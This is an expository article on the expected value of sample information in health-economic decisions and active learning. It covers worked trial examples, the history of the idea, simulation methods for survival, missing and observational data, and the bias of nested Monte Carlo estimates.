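# Expected Value of Sample Information in Active Learning and Medical Decision Making

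## What it means to value data before collecting them

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average amount by which a planned set of data would improve a decision, calculated before anyone collects the data. A health service can use it to judge whether another clinical trial would be worth its cost, and a company training a classifier can use it to judge whether one more labelled example would be worth the annotator's time. The calculation belongs to Bayesian decision theory, in which people express uncertainty as probabilities and choose the action with the best expected result.

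Such a number is needed because poor decisions do harm. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020), a report for ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, starts from a health system with a fixed budget. In that system, a poor choice of treatment means lost health, since the same money would have done more good elsewhere. Data lower the chance of a poor choice, but collecting them takes money and time, and some studies, however well run, would not change what anyone does.

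### A decision, a payoff and a prior

Suppose a health service must adopt or reject a new treatment. Adopting it pays £10,000 × (response rate − 0.5) per patient, where the response rate is the share of patients whom the treatment helps. Rejecting it pays nothing. If the service adopts the treatment, it gains £1,000 per patient at a response rate of 0.6, loses £1,000 at 0.4, and breaks even at 0.5.

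Health economists call this kind of payoff *net monetary benefit*, which is the health gained, converted to money at a fixed rate, minus the cost of treatment. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as less. Suppose a responder gains half a QALY, the service values a QALY at £20,000, and treating a patient costs £5,000. Net monetary benefit is then £10,000 × response rate − £5,000, which is the payoff above in another form. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) treats the conversion rate as the decision maker's willingness to pay for a unit of benefit, so it varies with who is deciding.

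The true response rate is unknown, so the service describes its uncertainty with a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what it knows before collecting new data. Here the prior is Beta(2,3). Beta distributions are a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(a,b) has mean a/(a+b), and one can think of a and b as the numbers of responders and non-responders already on record. The mean here is 0.4, but it is based on little evidence, and the prior still leaves a 31% chance that the true rate is above one half.

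Bayes' rule uses new data to update the prior to a *posterior*, the distribution that describes what is known after seeing the data. With a Beta prior and yes-or-no outcomes, the update is simple addition. If a trial finds s responders and f non-responders, Beta(2,3) becomes Beta(2+s, 3+f).

On present knowledge, the treatment has an expected payoff of £10,000 × (0.4 − 0.5), or −£1,000 per patient, so the service rejects it and gets £0. Because the payoff is linear in the response rate, this choice depends only on the mean of the rate's distribution. The spread affects how much the service should pay to learn more.

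### The formula, worked by hand

Let d stand for a decision and X for the results of a trial with n participants. Then

EVSI(n) = average over X of [max over d of E(payoff of d given X)] − max over d of E(payoff of d)

where E means the expected value. The last term is what the decision is worth today, and in the example it is £0. To get the first term, the analyst lists every result the trial could produce. For each result she updates the prior, picks the better action and notes its expected payoff. She then averages those payoffs, weighting each result by its probability under the prior.

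A single participant responds with probability 0.4. If they respond, the posterior is Beta(3,3), with a mean of 0.5 and an expected payoff from adoption of exactly £0. If they don't, the posterior is Beta(2,4), the mean falls to one third, and the service still rejects. The expected payoff is £0 in both cases, so EVSI(1) = £0.

The service does learn something from the participant, because its estimate moves up by a tenth or down by a fifteenth. But even the best possible result only brings the estimate to the break-even point, where the service is indifferent between adopting and rejecting and would gain nothing by switching.

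Data from two participants can change the service's decision. Both respond with probability 2/5 × 3/6 = 0.2 (the second fraction is larger because the first response raises the estimate). The posterior is then Beta(4,3), with a mean of 4/7, and adoption is worth an expected £10,000 × (4/7 − 1/2) = £714.29. With one response or none, the mean stays below one half and the service still decides against adoption. So EVSI(2) = 0.2 × £714.29 = £142.86 per patient.

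A third participant adds nothing to this. After two participants, the posterior's counts sum to an odd number, so they cannot be equal. One more observation can make them equal but cannot change which is larger. The same holds for every odd-numbered participant in the example.

If x of ten participants respond, the posterior mean is (2 + x)/15, which exceeds one half only when x is six or more. Under the prior, the probability of x responders is (x+1)(12−x)(11−x)/2002.

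| Responders out of 10 | Probability | Posterior mean | Expected payoff of adopting | Contribution to EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 72.0% | below 0.5 | negative, so reject | £0 |
| 6 | 10.5% | 0.533 | £333.33 | £34.97 |
| 7 | 8.0% | 0.600 | £1,000.00 | £79.92 |
| 8 | 5.4% | 0.667 | £1,666.67 | £89.91 |
| 9 | 3.0% | 0.733 | £2,333.33 | £69.93 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.800 | £3,000.00 | £32.97 |

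The last column adds to £307.69 before rounding. The trial would change the decision in 28% of cases, and all of its value comes from those cases.

### Perfect information as a ceiling

The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning every uncertain quantity exactly. In the formula, the true response rate replaces the data X. The service would adopt the treatment whenever the rate exceeds one half, which has probability 0.3125, and would then gain an average of £1,400 per patient. The EVPI is therefore £437.50 per patient. No trial of this treatment, however large, can be worth more than that, and a trial with ten participants already provides 70% of this value.

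How quickly a study's value approaches its maximum depends on the payoff as well as the data. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues, 2023) considers a decision maker who wants an accurate estimate and is penalized in proportion to the squared error. With a Beta(a,b) prior, a sample of n then yields n/(n + a + b) of the greatest possible gain. The table compares this share with the share for the adopt-or-reject problem, using the same prior and the same participants.

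| Participants | EVSI per patient, adopt or reject | Share of the ceiling, adopt or reject | Share of the ceiling, estimating the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | £142.86 | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | £307.69 | 70% | 67% |
| No limit | £437.50 | 100% | 100% |

The first participant provides a sixth of the total possible value to someone who only wants to know the response rate, but no value to someone who must choose whether to adopt or reject. The value is zero in the second case because the choice is between two actions separated by a threshold, and small samples do not have zero value in general.

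Most real decisions depend on several unknowns, and analysts want to know which ones deserve a study. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning some of the uncertain quantities exactly while the rest stay uncertain. Suppose the cost of the treatment is also unknown, and is £4,000 or £6,000 with equal probability, whatever the response rate. The average cost remains £5,000, so the service still rejects the treatment. Learning the response rate alone is still worth £437.50. Learning the cost alone is worth nothing, because even at £4,000 the treatment only breaks even at the expected response rate of 0.4. Learning both is worth £512, £74.50 more than the two separate values together, so a quantity that is worth nothing to learn alone can be worth studying once another is known.

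Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Value of Information* that EVPPI is useful in practice because it is an upper limit on the value of any data that inform only the quantity in question. If the limit for some quantity is below the price of the cheapest study, there is no need to design the study. However, a high EVPPI does not mean that an affordable study would capture much of that value.

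### Models with many unknowns

In real evaluations, the payoff usually comes from a decision model rather than a simple formula. The model is a computer program that takes in quantities such as the effect of a drug, the risk of side effects and the price of a hospital bed, and returns the expected cost and health gain of each option. Analysts give every uncertain input a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw a value for each input and run the model, thousands of times in all. Health economists call this *probabilistic analysis*, or probabilistic sensitivity analysis. It produces a list of plausible payoffs for each option, and the average of each list is the expected payoff in the EVSI formula.

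Jackson and colleagues' 2021 guide includes a small example, a model with six uncertain inputs that estimates how many strokes a year a city would avoid if it halved the fine-particle pollution from traffic. When they set every input to its best guess, the model returned 329 strokes avoided. When they let the inputs vary, the average result was 375, with a 95% range from about 120 to 800. The two answers differ because the model is not linear, so the output at the average inputs is not the average output. A decision maker who needs the policy to prevent at least 500 strokes would reject it on either figure. But the true number could be above 500, and all the value of further research comes from that possibility.

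EVPI takes almost no extra work to compute from such runs. In each run the inputs are known, so the analyst can see which option would have been best and how much better it would have been than the option she now prefers. EVPI is the average of those differences. EVSI is harder to compute because a planned study would reduce the uncertainty about the inputs without eliminating it.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone* compares eight strategies for preventing infection and fever in elderly patients after a stroke, and values a QALY at €50,000. Its EVPI is €8,959 per person. The EVSI of a new study rises from €1,697 at the smallest sample size to €7,549 at the largest, and each additional group of participants adds less than the one before. The largest single EVPPI, €3,353, is for the early disability outcomes of patients who receive all three drugs.

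### Why the value is never negative

EVSI can be zero but never negative for a decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If d\* is the best action today, the decision maker can still take it whatever data arrive, so the best action given the data has an expected payoff at least as high as that of d\* given the same data. Averaging the payoff of the best action over all possible data sets gives the first term of the EVSI formula. Averaging the payoff of d\* gives its expected payoff today, because posterior expectations average back to the prior expectation. (With one participant, for instance, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/3 gives 0.4 again.) EVSI is the difference between these two averages, so it is zero or more.

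The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give a stricter version. When a decision maker can wait at no cost for an experiment that might change the decision, waiting is strictly better than deciding now. "Might change" must mean a change to a strictly better option, since otherwise the single participant above would be a counterexample. "At no cost" means that the study is free and that patients lose nothing while they wait for it.

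Parsons, Niu and Bao (2020), in *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis*, point out that the standard calculation assumes one prior and one model for both planning and analysis, and a Bayesian rule for the decision itself. Without these conditions, the data are no longer guaranteed to have a non-negative expected value. For example, the health service might run the two-participant trial and adopt the treatment if anyone responds. With probability 0.2, both participants respond and adoption gains an expected £714.29 per patient. With probability 0.4, only one responds, the posterior mean is 3/7, and adoption loses an expected £714.29 per patient. Overall, the health service loses an expected £142.86 per patient compared with ignoring the trial.

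Even for a careful Bayesian, the guarantee that collecting data won't make decisions worse holds only on average. If the true response rate is 0.4, both participants in a sample of two will still respond 16% of the time. The service will then adopt the treatment, which is the right decision given what it has seen, and lose £1,000 per patient.

### Where the idea came from

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in their 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. They called the method preposterior analysis because the analyst reasons about possible posteriors before seeing the data. They also derived exact formulas for several mathematically convenient pairings of data and prior, including yes-or-no outcomes with a Beta prior under squared-error loss.

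In his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", Ronald Howard criticized the practice of measuring information by probabilities alone, as Claude Shannon had done for communication. On Shannon's measure, two equally probable events carry the same amount of information even if one is trivial and the other ruinous. Howard argued that no such measure could capture how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, since it leaves out the consequences. He also showed that the value of resolving several uncertainties together can differ from the sum of their separate values, even when they are independent, as with the cost and the response rate above.

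For a long time few people could use the theory. Parsons and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the computation. Fleischhacker and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley as saying that the question of sample size "is embarrassingly difficult to answer".

The turning point in health economics was Karl Claxton's paper *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). Medical research had long relied on significance tests, in which a new treatment must beat the old one by more than chance would easily explain. Claxton argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Some treatment has to be given in the meantime, and staying with the old one is also a choice. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) concludes that a service that holds back a treatment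 with a positive but non-significant expected benefit leaves patients worse off in expectation and gains nothing in return.

The ten-participant trial shows how large that cost can be. Suppose the service adopts the treatment only if a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects a response rate of one half. At least nine of the ten participants must then respond, since a treatment with a rate of one half would produce eight or more responses 5.5% of the time. Under this rule the trial is worth £102.90 per patient instead of £307.69. Two thirds of the data's value is lost because the service rejects the treatment after six, seven or eight responses, when adoption already has the higher expected payoff.

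For Claxton, uncertainty still matters to a separate decision, whether to pay for more research, and value of information is the tool for making it. His rule seems most secure where a health service can cheaply reverse its decision. Comparing expected payoffs today leaves out a reason to wait when adoption means buying expensive equipment or makes a later trial impossible.

Who first applied these methods in medicine depends on how one defines the field. *Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* credits Claxton with first proposing them in the health economics literature, though Thompson had already adapted the principles to health care. The influence of Claxton and his colleagues at the University of York is clearer. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the university's submission to a national research assessment (the REF),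 lists two externally funded pilot studies, support from NICE (the British body that appraises treatments), and a commission to apply the methods to research priorities in the United States.

### One trial or thousands of labels

Machine learning has its own version of this problem. A classifier learns from examples marked with the right answer, or *label*, which a person usually has to supply. In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses which examples that person should label, typically from a large *pool* of unlabelled ones. The aim is to train a good classifier with far fewer labels than random selection would need.

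*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) traces Bayesian active learning back to the decision theory of Raiffa and Schlaifer, among others. It defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that a decision maker can achieve with present knowledge, and values data by the expected reduction in that uncertainty. If loss is the negative of payoff, this expected reduction is EVSI. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth, the value of data equals the expected gain in Shannon information. The measure that Howard rejected is therefore a special case of the one he wanted. It is correct for a decision maker whose payoff is the logarithmic score, but not obviously correct for anyone else.

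Many active learners nonetheless choose data by Shannon's measure or by the variance of predictions, without specifying what the predictions are for. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) described an early exception in *Selective Supervision*. They wanted to sort several thousand voice messages into categories, and labeling a message meant that somebody had to listen to it. They put a price on each kind of misclassification and on each label, in the same currency. Their "value of information" for a message is the expected reduction in the total cost of errors across all the messages, minus the price of the label. Because the price is already subtracted, this quantity is closer to what health economists call the expected net benefit of sampling (EVSI multiplied by the number of people affected, minus the cost of the study) than to EVSI itself.

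The term "perfect information" can also be misleading. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) uses the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to choose which observations of a monitored structure to label. Each label reveals the structure's true condition, so it is perfect information for the maintenance decision at hand, but it is one more data point in a sample for the classifier that learns from it.

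The two fields differ in how much data they value at a time and how often they do it. A health economist values a whole study, and the decision that follows applies to a population. If 10,000 patients stand to benefit, the ten-participant trial, worth £307.69 per patient, is worth about £3.1 million in total. The choice is usually among a few designs. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, which concerns an online programme to help people keep weight off, compares 24 possible trials. Analysts can let a computer run for hours on such a question because they ask it only once.

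An active learner acquires data often and in small amounts. Kapoor and colleagues value each candidate label as if it were the only one they would ever add, acquire the best one, retrain the classifier, and repeat. A single observation can have zero expected value if no possible result would change the decision, and this is a much more pressing problem for their method than for a trial of several hundred patients. Repeating the selection after every label also limits how much computation is practical in each round. With two possible labels and 5,000 messages in the pool, an exact search needs 10,000 hypothetical updates of the classifier to choose each label.

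## Simulating the data a proposed study would produce

The analyst could list every possible result of the ten-participant trial and work out each one's probability. A trial that follows hundreds of patients for years and records their survival, costs and quality of life has too many possible results to list. She therefore has a computer generate several thousand plausible data sets from the study and uses them in place of the full list.

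To simulate each data set, the computer first draws a value for every uncertain input from the prior, then draws the data that the study would yield if those values were true. In the running example, it might draw a response rate of 0.55 from Beta(2,3) and then ten participants, six of whom respond. The next pair might be a rate of 0.21 and one responder. Heath, Strong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simulating Study Data to Support Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations* that a probabilistic analysis already supplies the first draw, so the analyst only has to add a simulated data set to each run.

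Skipping the first draw is a serious mistake. Suppose the analyst fixes the response rate at her best guess of 0.4 and simulates only the participants. Six or more of the ten then respond in 17% of simulated trials instead of 28%, and the trial appears to be worth £101 per patient instead of £308. Fixing the rate rules out the possibility that the treatment is better than she thinks, which is the reason for running the trial.

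### What the study measures

A decision model can have dozens of inputs, and most studies inform only a few of them. A randomized trial usually informs the relative effect of a treatment, a cohort study informs how often an event happens under current care, and insurance claims inform costs. The simulation still varies the remaining inputs from run to run because they affect the payoff. If the prior links an input that the study measures to one that it doesn't, the data provide information about both, and drawing all the inputs jointly accounts for this link.

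The analyst also needs a *likelihood*, a rule that gives the probability of any set of results for given values of the inputs. The right likelihood depends on the type of outcome the study measures. The table gives common cases, mostly from the tutorial by Heath and colleagues.

| Outcome | Drawn from the prior | Drawn for each participant | Possible summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event, such as a stroke | Probability of the event | Yes or no | Number of events |
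| Blood pressure | Population mean | A normal value around that mean | Sample mean |
| Time until a cancer progresses | Monthly probability p of progression | An exponential time with rate −log(1 − p) | Number of progressions and total time at risk |
| Effect of a treatment on an event | Baseline risk and log odds ratio | Treatment arm, then yes or no | Estimated log odds ratio |

Continuous outcomes involve two variances that are easy to confuse. In the tutorial's blood pressure example, the population mean lies somewhere between 120 and 130, so the variance representing the analyst's uncertainty about it is about 8. The variance between individuals is 80. Simulating participants with the smaller variance would make each one seem almost ten times as informative as they are.

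If a study records several outcomes, they may be correlated. For example, patients whose cancer progresses sooner may also have more side effects. Heath and colleagues warn that an analyst who leaves out the correlation is assuming with certainty that it is zero. She can instead estimate it from earlier data or ask experts for an estimate.

When records from a similar study exist, an analyst can reuse them instead of choosing a distribution. She resamples the old data set with replacement, in place of drawing from the prior, and then samples the new participants from the resampled set. Whichever method she uses, she has no real data from the proposed study to compare the results with, but she can check that no simulated participant lives to 150 and that the simulated variances match the ones she specified.

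### A few numbers for each data set

Many of the faster ways to calculate EVSI need only a *summary statistic*, a few numbers that stand for a whole data set. In the running example, the number of responders is enough, since the order in which people respond adds no information about the response rate.

A poor summary of a trial's data reduces the trial's value. If the only record of the ten-participant trial is a yes or no on whether the result was statistically significant, the trial is worth at most £102.90 per patient, however that record is later analysed. A yes or no on whether at least six participants responded preserves the trial's full value of £307.69, because the adopt-or-reject decision depends only on that.

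Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently*, advise choosing a summary that reflects how the trial team will analyse the real data. For a two-arm trial, this can mean fitting the planned statistical model to each simulated data set and keeping the estimated treatment effect. A summary more informative than the one the team will actually use would overstate the study's value, as would combining the new data with earlier evidence in the EVSI calculation if the eventual analysis does not.

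### Patients who are still alive at the cut-off

Survival data are harder to simulate because many patients are often still alive when a trial's results are published. Their survival times are *censored*, meaning we know only that they lived at least until a certain date. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, counts 229 appraisals of new cancer drugs by NICE between 2011 and 2022. In 69% of them, fewer than half of the trial's participants had died, and in 37%, fewer than a fifth had. In such cases, the proposed study is often a longer follow-up of the same patients.

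*An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (Vervaart, Strong and colleagues, 2021) starts from the trial's results so far. Only patients who are alive and still in the trial at the cut-off can supply new data, and they can only die after it. If S(t) is the probability of surviving to month t, a patient alive at month 12 survives to a later month t with probability S(t)/S(12).

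Suppose patients die at a constant rate of 0.02 per month, so that S(12) is 0.787. For each patient alive at month 12, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 0.787 and finds the month at which the survival curve falls to that number. A draw of 0.60 gives a death at 25.5 months. If the extended follow-up stops at month 24, the computer records this patient as alive at 24 months. Picking numbers between 0 and 1 instead would make some of these patients die in the first 12 months, which they have already survived.

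The method then reduces each arm's simulated data to the number of deaths and the total time at risk. In two synthetic trials, Vervaart and colleagues found that this summary gave almost the same EVSI as a much slower calculation using the full data.

They measured the payoff as average survival over 20 years. In the trial where the risk of death rose over time, another 12 months of follow-up was worth 4.28 months of life per patient, assuming survival followed a Weibull curve, a standard choice. When they allowed for four possible curves, the value rose to 7.52 months, because longer follow-up also helps to show which curve is right. Some of this increase is doubtful, because one of the four, the log-normal curve, cannot represent a risk of death that keeps rising, as it did in this trial. It still received a weight of 22% because it fitted the first year well, and it predicted average survival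 of 110 months on the new treatment, compared with 51 for the Weibull. Vervaart and colleagues acknowledge that weights based on statistical fit don't account for whether a long-term prediction is plausible.

Health economists also often assume that a drug's benefit fades after patients stop taking it. The resulting survival curve usually has no convenient formula from which to draw survival times. Vervaart, Aas and colleagues (2023), in *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations*, solve this by drawing survival times from the decision model's output, the share of patients alive at the end of each month. In their example, simulating the data took more than 33 hours by numerical integration and 33 seconds or less by the new methods, with closely matching results. With 100 patients per arm and one year of follow-up, allowing the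 benefit to fade roughly doubled the EVSI for survival data, from 2,711 to 5,433 per patient in the model's currency.

Patients also drop out of real trials. Vervaart applied these methods to KEYNOTE-426, a trial of pembrolizumab combined with axitinib for advanced kidney cancer. Only 156 of its 861 patients had died when NICE appraised the treatment. Another 35 had dropped out, so he excluded them from the patients who could supply new data and simulated further dropout at a similar rate. Ignoring future dropout would have overstated how many patients were likely to remain, and could have made the EVSI estimate too high.

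### When outcomes go missing

A common way to allow for dropout is to work out how many complete records a study needs and then recruit extra people. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* (2018) increases the best number of complete cases to allow for the rate at which women failed to return quality-of-life questionnaires. If a study needs n complete records and researchers expect a share p to be missing, they recruit n/(1 − p) people. This treats missing data only as a reduction in sample size, which is reasonable only if the people who drop out are no different from those who stay.

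Suppose, for example, that every responder in the ten-participant trial reports back but half of the non-responders drop out, so that 30% of outcomes go missing on average. If the health service analyses the remaining records as though they were the whole trial, it adopts the treatment 44% of the time instead of 28%. The trial is then worth £209 per patient. It would be worth £262 if the same share of outcomes went missing by chance, and an analyst who assumed complete data would have valued it at £308. In this extreme case a better analysis could recover the full £308, since anyone who is missing must be a non-responder.

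Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, include missing data in the simulation. They give each simulated patient an age and a count of other illnesses, both of which affect the outcome, and then delete half of the outcomes. In one version, outcomes are more likely to be missing for older and sicker patients. Statisticians call this *missing at random* because the recorded characteristics account for the pattern. In the other version, the chance that an outcome is missing also depends on the outcome itself, which makes the data *missing not at random*.

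Analysts use multiple imputation to handle missing outcomes. They fill in each missing outcome 20 times with plausible values predicted from the patient's other characteristics, then combine the 20 results. The estimate is unbiased when the recorded characteristics account for the missingness, but not when the missingness also depends on the outcome itself.

The tests used two decision models. The first is simple, with a normally distributed outcome and a trial of 100 participants. The second compares two equally effective chemotherapy treatments, the more expensive of which has fewer side effects. Its trial measures how often side effects occur in 1,000 participants. The table shows how far EVSI fell below its value with complete data, averaged over a range of willingness-to-pay values.

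| Simulated data | Normal model | Chemotherapy model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at random, imputed | 13% | 10% |
| Incomplete records discarded | 23% | 13% |
| Missing not at random, imputed | 29% | 19% |
| Missing at random, imputed, larger sample | 1% | 2% |

The larger samples in the last row have 210 and 2,450 participants, where the usual formula gives 200 and 2,000. Benetti and colleagues found these sizes by simulating larger and larger trials until the imputed estimate varied as little as the estimate from complete data, which is quicker than recalculating EVSI at every size. They attribute the usual formula's shortfall partly to the noise that imputation adds and partly to not knowing beforehand which records will go missing. The second effect is small in the running example. If half of all outcomes go missing by chance, recruiting 20 people gives ten outcomes on average, but the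 trial is worth £299 instead of £308, because getting only nine outcomes lowers its value by £21 and getting an eleventh adds nothing.

The case against the usual formula rests mainly on the chemotherapy model, since 210 is barely different from 200. Losing half of the outcomes is also a severe test, because a review cited by Benetti and colleagues found an average loss of about 20%, although some studies lost more than 60%.

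The losses for data missing not at random call for more caution. In the normal model, outcomes vary so widely that a patient one standard deviation above average is almost certain to go missing, which would happen in few real trials. In another respect the losses are probably too small, because the EVSI calculation regresses the payoff on the summary statistic across the simulated data sets, which automatically adjusts for any bias the analyst has simulated. A trial team that used the biased estimate without correcting it would make worse decisions, as the health service did above.

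### When nobody randomizes

Many proposed studies would use hospital records or registries, where doctors and patients choose the treatment. If younger patients tend to get the new drug, the patients who get it may do better because they are younger. This is *confounding*, and a simulation that assigns treatment at random leaves it out.

Researchers who analyse such records often use *target trial emulation*. They write down the randomized trial that would answer their question and then imitate it as closely as the records allow. Benetti, Baio and Heath reverse the process in *Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026). Their "inverse target trial emulation" starts with a simulated randomized trial and turns it into confounded data:

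1. Simulate a randomized trial from the drawn inputs, with more participants than the final study will have.
2. Discard participants at random, but make older people more likely to go if they received the treatment and younger people more likely to go if they did not.
3. Stop when a set number have gone from each arm.

The remaining patients' outcomes do not change, but the treated group is now younger than the untreated group. Starting from a randomized trial keeps the data linked to the decision model, whose inputs describe the effect of treatment in the whole population.

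The simulated analyst then corrects for confounding with *inverse probability weighting*. She uses each patient's characteristics to estimate their chance of receiving the treatment, and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. A treated patient who had a 20% chance of treatment counts five times. If she has the right model of who gets treated, the weighted estimate agrees on average with the randomized one, but it is noisier because it relies heavily on a few people.

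Benetti and colleagues used the same two decision models as before. In both, EVSI was lower with observational data than with randomized data, even after weighting. They show the difference as curves but give no percentages. EVSI fell further when they increased the imbalance in the chemotherapy model and kept the final sample size the same. In the normal model, the observational study needed about 180 participants to match a randomized trial with 100. In the chemotherapy model, it needed about 2,250 to match a trial with 1,000.

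A standard shortcut would have given 1,792 patients for the chemotherapy study. It calculates an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients who would carry the same information, which here was 558 out of 1,000. Benetti and colleagues attribute the shortfall to EVSI rising more and more slowly as a sample grows. This explanation is unconvincing because their own method assumes that two studies with equally precise estimates have about the same EVSI, regardless of how EVSI grows with sample size. A more likely reason is that the shortcut does not account for any relationship between patients' weights and their outcomes.

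These sample sizes also depend on the assumption that the records contain every characteristic that affects both treatment and outcome. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) stresses that emulating a trial does not fix unmeasured confounding, poor measurement or incomplete follow-up. These problems matter more in some studies than in others. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the results of emulated trials and those of the randomized trials they imitated. The correlation was 0.93 for close imitations and 0.53 for the rest, although the researchers made that split only after seeing the results.

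Extra patients cannot make up for a bias of unknown size. Suppose a registry study estimates a response rate of about 0.4, and unmeasured confounding could shift the estimate up or down with a standard deviation of five percentage points. However many patients the registry holds, the health service learns no more from the study than it would from an unbiased sample of about 96 patients (0.4 × 0.6 divided by 0.05²). If an analyst simulated the registry data as unbiased, the study's estimated value would keep rising with sample size towards the value of knowing the response rate exactly.

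One remedy is to draw the bias from a prior along with the other inputs. *Application of quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in cost–effectiveness modelling* (2022) shows how to carry uncertainty about an unmeasured confounder through a cost-effectiveness model, using a simulated non-randomized comparison of survival. In an EVSI calculation, the same draws would be used to simulate the study's data, and the value of a very large registry study would then level off below that of a large randomized trial.

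## Computing the value by nested simulation, and why it is slow

Once the analyst has simulated a data set, she has to work out what the health service would do after seeing it. A simple formula gives the answer in the running example, but decision models with dozens of inputs rarely have one. For those models, she estimates each option's expected payoff with a second simulation inside the first, a method called *nested Monte Carlo*.

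Brennan, Chilcott and colleagues, in *A Two Level Monte Carlo Approach to Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information*, set out the procedure for health economists. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Draw a value for every input from the prior, and simulate the study's data from those values.
2. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior given the simulated data.
3. Draw the inputs from that posterior many times, and run the decision model on each draw.
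4. Average each option's payoff over those runs, and record the highest average.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for many data sets, and average the recorded values.
6. Subtract the expected payoff of the best option today, which the probabilistic analysis has already supplied.

Step 3 is the *inner loop* and step 5 is the *outer loop*. The analyst uses the values drawn in step 1 only to generate the data and must not reuse them in step 3, because the health service will see the data but not the true values.

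Step 2 can itself take a lot of computation. When the posterior has no convenient formula, analysts use *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which moves step by step through the possible input values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They have to run MCMC separately for every simulated data set.

Brennan and colleagues tried the algorithm on an invented comparison of two drugs with 19 uncertain inputs, using 1,000 draws in each loop. Measuring how long the response to the newer drug lasts in a sample of 50 patients was worth £768 per patient, compared with £803 for knowing the duration exactly. Thirteen of the inputs were each worth less than £5 to study alone.

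### Counting the model runs

If the analyst simulates 1,000 data sets and takes 10,000 inner draws for each, she runs the model 10 million times. At 0.1 seconds a run, computing the EVSI of one design at one sample size takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Comparing 24 trials, as the evaluation of the weight-maintenance programme did, would take about nine months. The runs are independent, so she can divide them among processors, but even with 100 processors the comparison would take nearly three days.

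Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, timed nested simulation on two health economic models, with 100,000 draws in each loop. A model of chemotherapy side effects took 42 days of processor time, and a model of chronic pain took 155 days for five sample sizes. Regression and other approximations took between 1.5 and 86 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates how slow nested simulation is, because the long runs were meant to supply a near-exact answer for checking the other methods. With 1,000 data sets and 10,000 inner draws for each, the chemotherapy model would have taken about an hour.

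That model is unusually fast, taking well under a thousandth of a second per run. The third model in the comparison, on screening for colorectal cancer, took about 0.1 seconds per run, and Heath and colleagues did not attempt nested simulation with it. In *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations*, Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010) used a model of multiple sclerosis that took seven seconds per run. They wanted to calculate EVPPI, which uses the same two loops, but with the outer loop drawing the true value of an input instead of a data set. With 10,000 draws in each loop, the calculation for just one of the model's 128 uncertain inputs would have taken 22 years.

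### Too few inner draws make the answer too high

Cutting the inner loop from 10,000 draws to 100 or ten saves time, but it adds noise to each option's average payoff, which biases the result upward. Suppose that, after some data set, adoption and rejection are equally good. Their estimated averages will differ by chance, and in step 4 the analyst records the higher one. This recorded value is too high on average. By Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum of several noisy averages is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. Because she takes the maximum for every data set, simulating more of them does not remove the bias.

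The table shows how bad nested simulation's average answer can be in the running example, when the analyst already knows that rejecting the treatment pays £0.

| Inner draws per data set | One participant | Ten participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £437.50 | £437.50 |
| 10 | £96 | £318 |
| 100 | £30 | £308 |
| 1,000 | £10 | £308 |
| 10,000 | £3 | £308 |
| Exact value | £0 | £307.69 |

With a single inner draw per simulated data set, nested simulation estimates the EVPI, whatever the study. Each draw comes from a posterior, but across all the simulated data sets the draws follow the prior. Choosing the better option for each draw is therefore the same as choosing with the response rate known exactly.

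For the ten-participant trial, the bias disappears by 100 draws because no possible result brings the two options within £333 of each other. In the one-participant trial, a response has probability 0.4 and leaves adoption and rejection exactly tied, so the bias falls only as the inverse square root of the number of draws. After 10,000 draws, nested simulation still values this trial at £3, although its true value is zero.

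Most proposed studies lie between these cases. Their results vary almost continuously, few results leave the options very nearly tied, and doubling the inner draws roughly halves the bias. In the multiple sclerosis model, Oakley and colleagues predicted a bias of £456 per patient with 500 inner draws, £214 with 1,000 and £20 with 10,000.

Oakley and colleagues made these predictions from a pilot of about 600 model runs. In the pilot, the analyst runs the model 30 times at each of 21 values of the input of interest, and estimates the mean and spread of every option's payoff. The analyst then adds as much random noise as a given number of inner draws would leave, and measures how far the recorded maximum rises. For a simple two-drug model, they predicted that ten inner draws would overestimate the EVPPI by about 15% of the EVPI, when the EVPPI itself was only 15% of the EVPI. They then repeated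 the full calculation 1,000 times and found almost the same bias.

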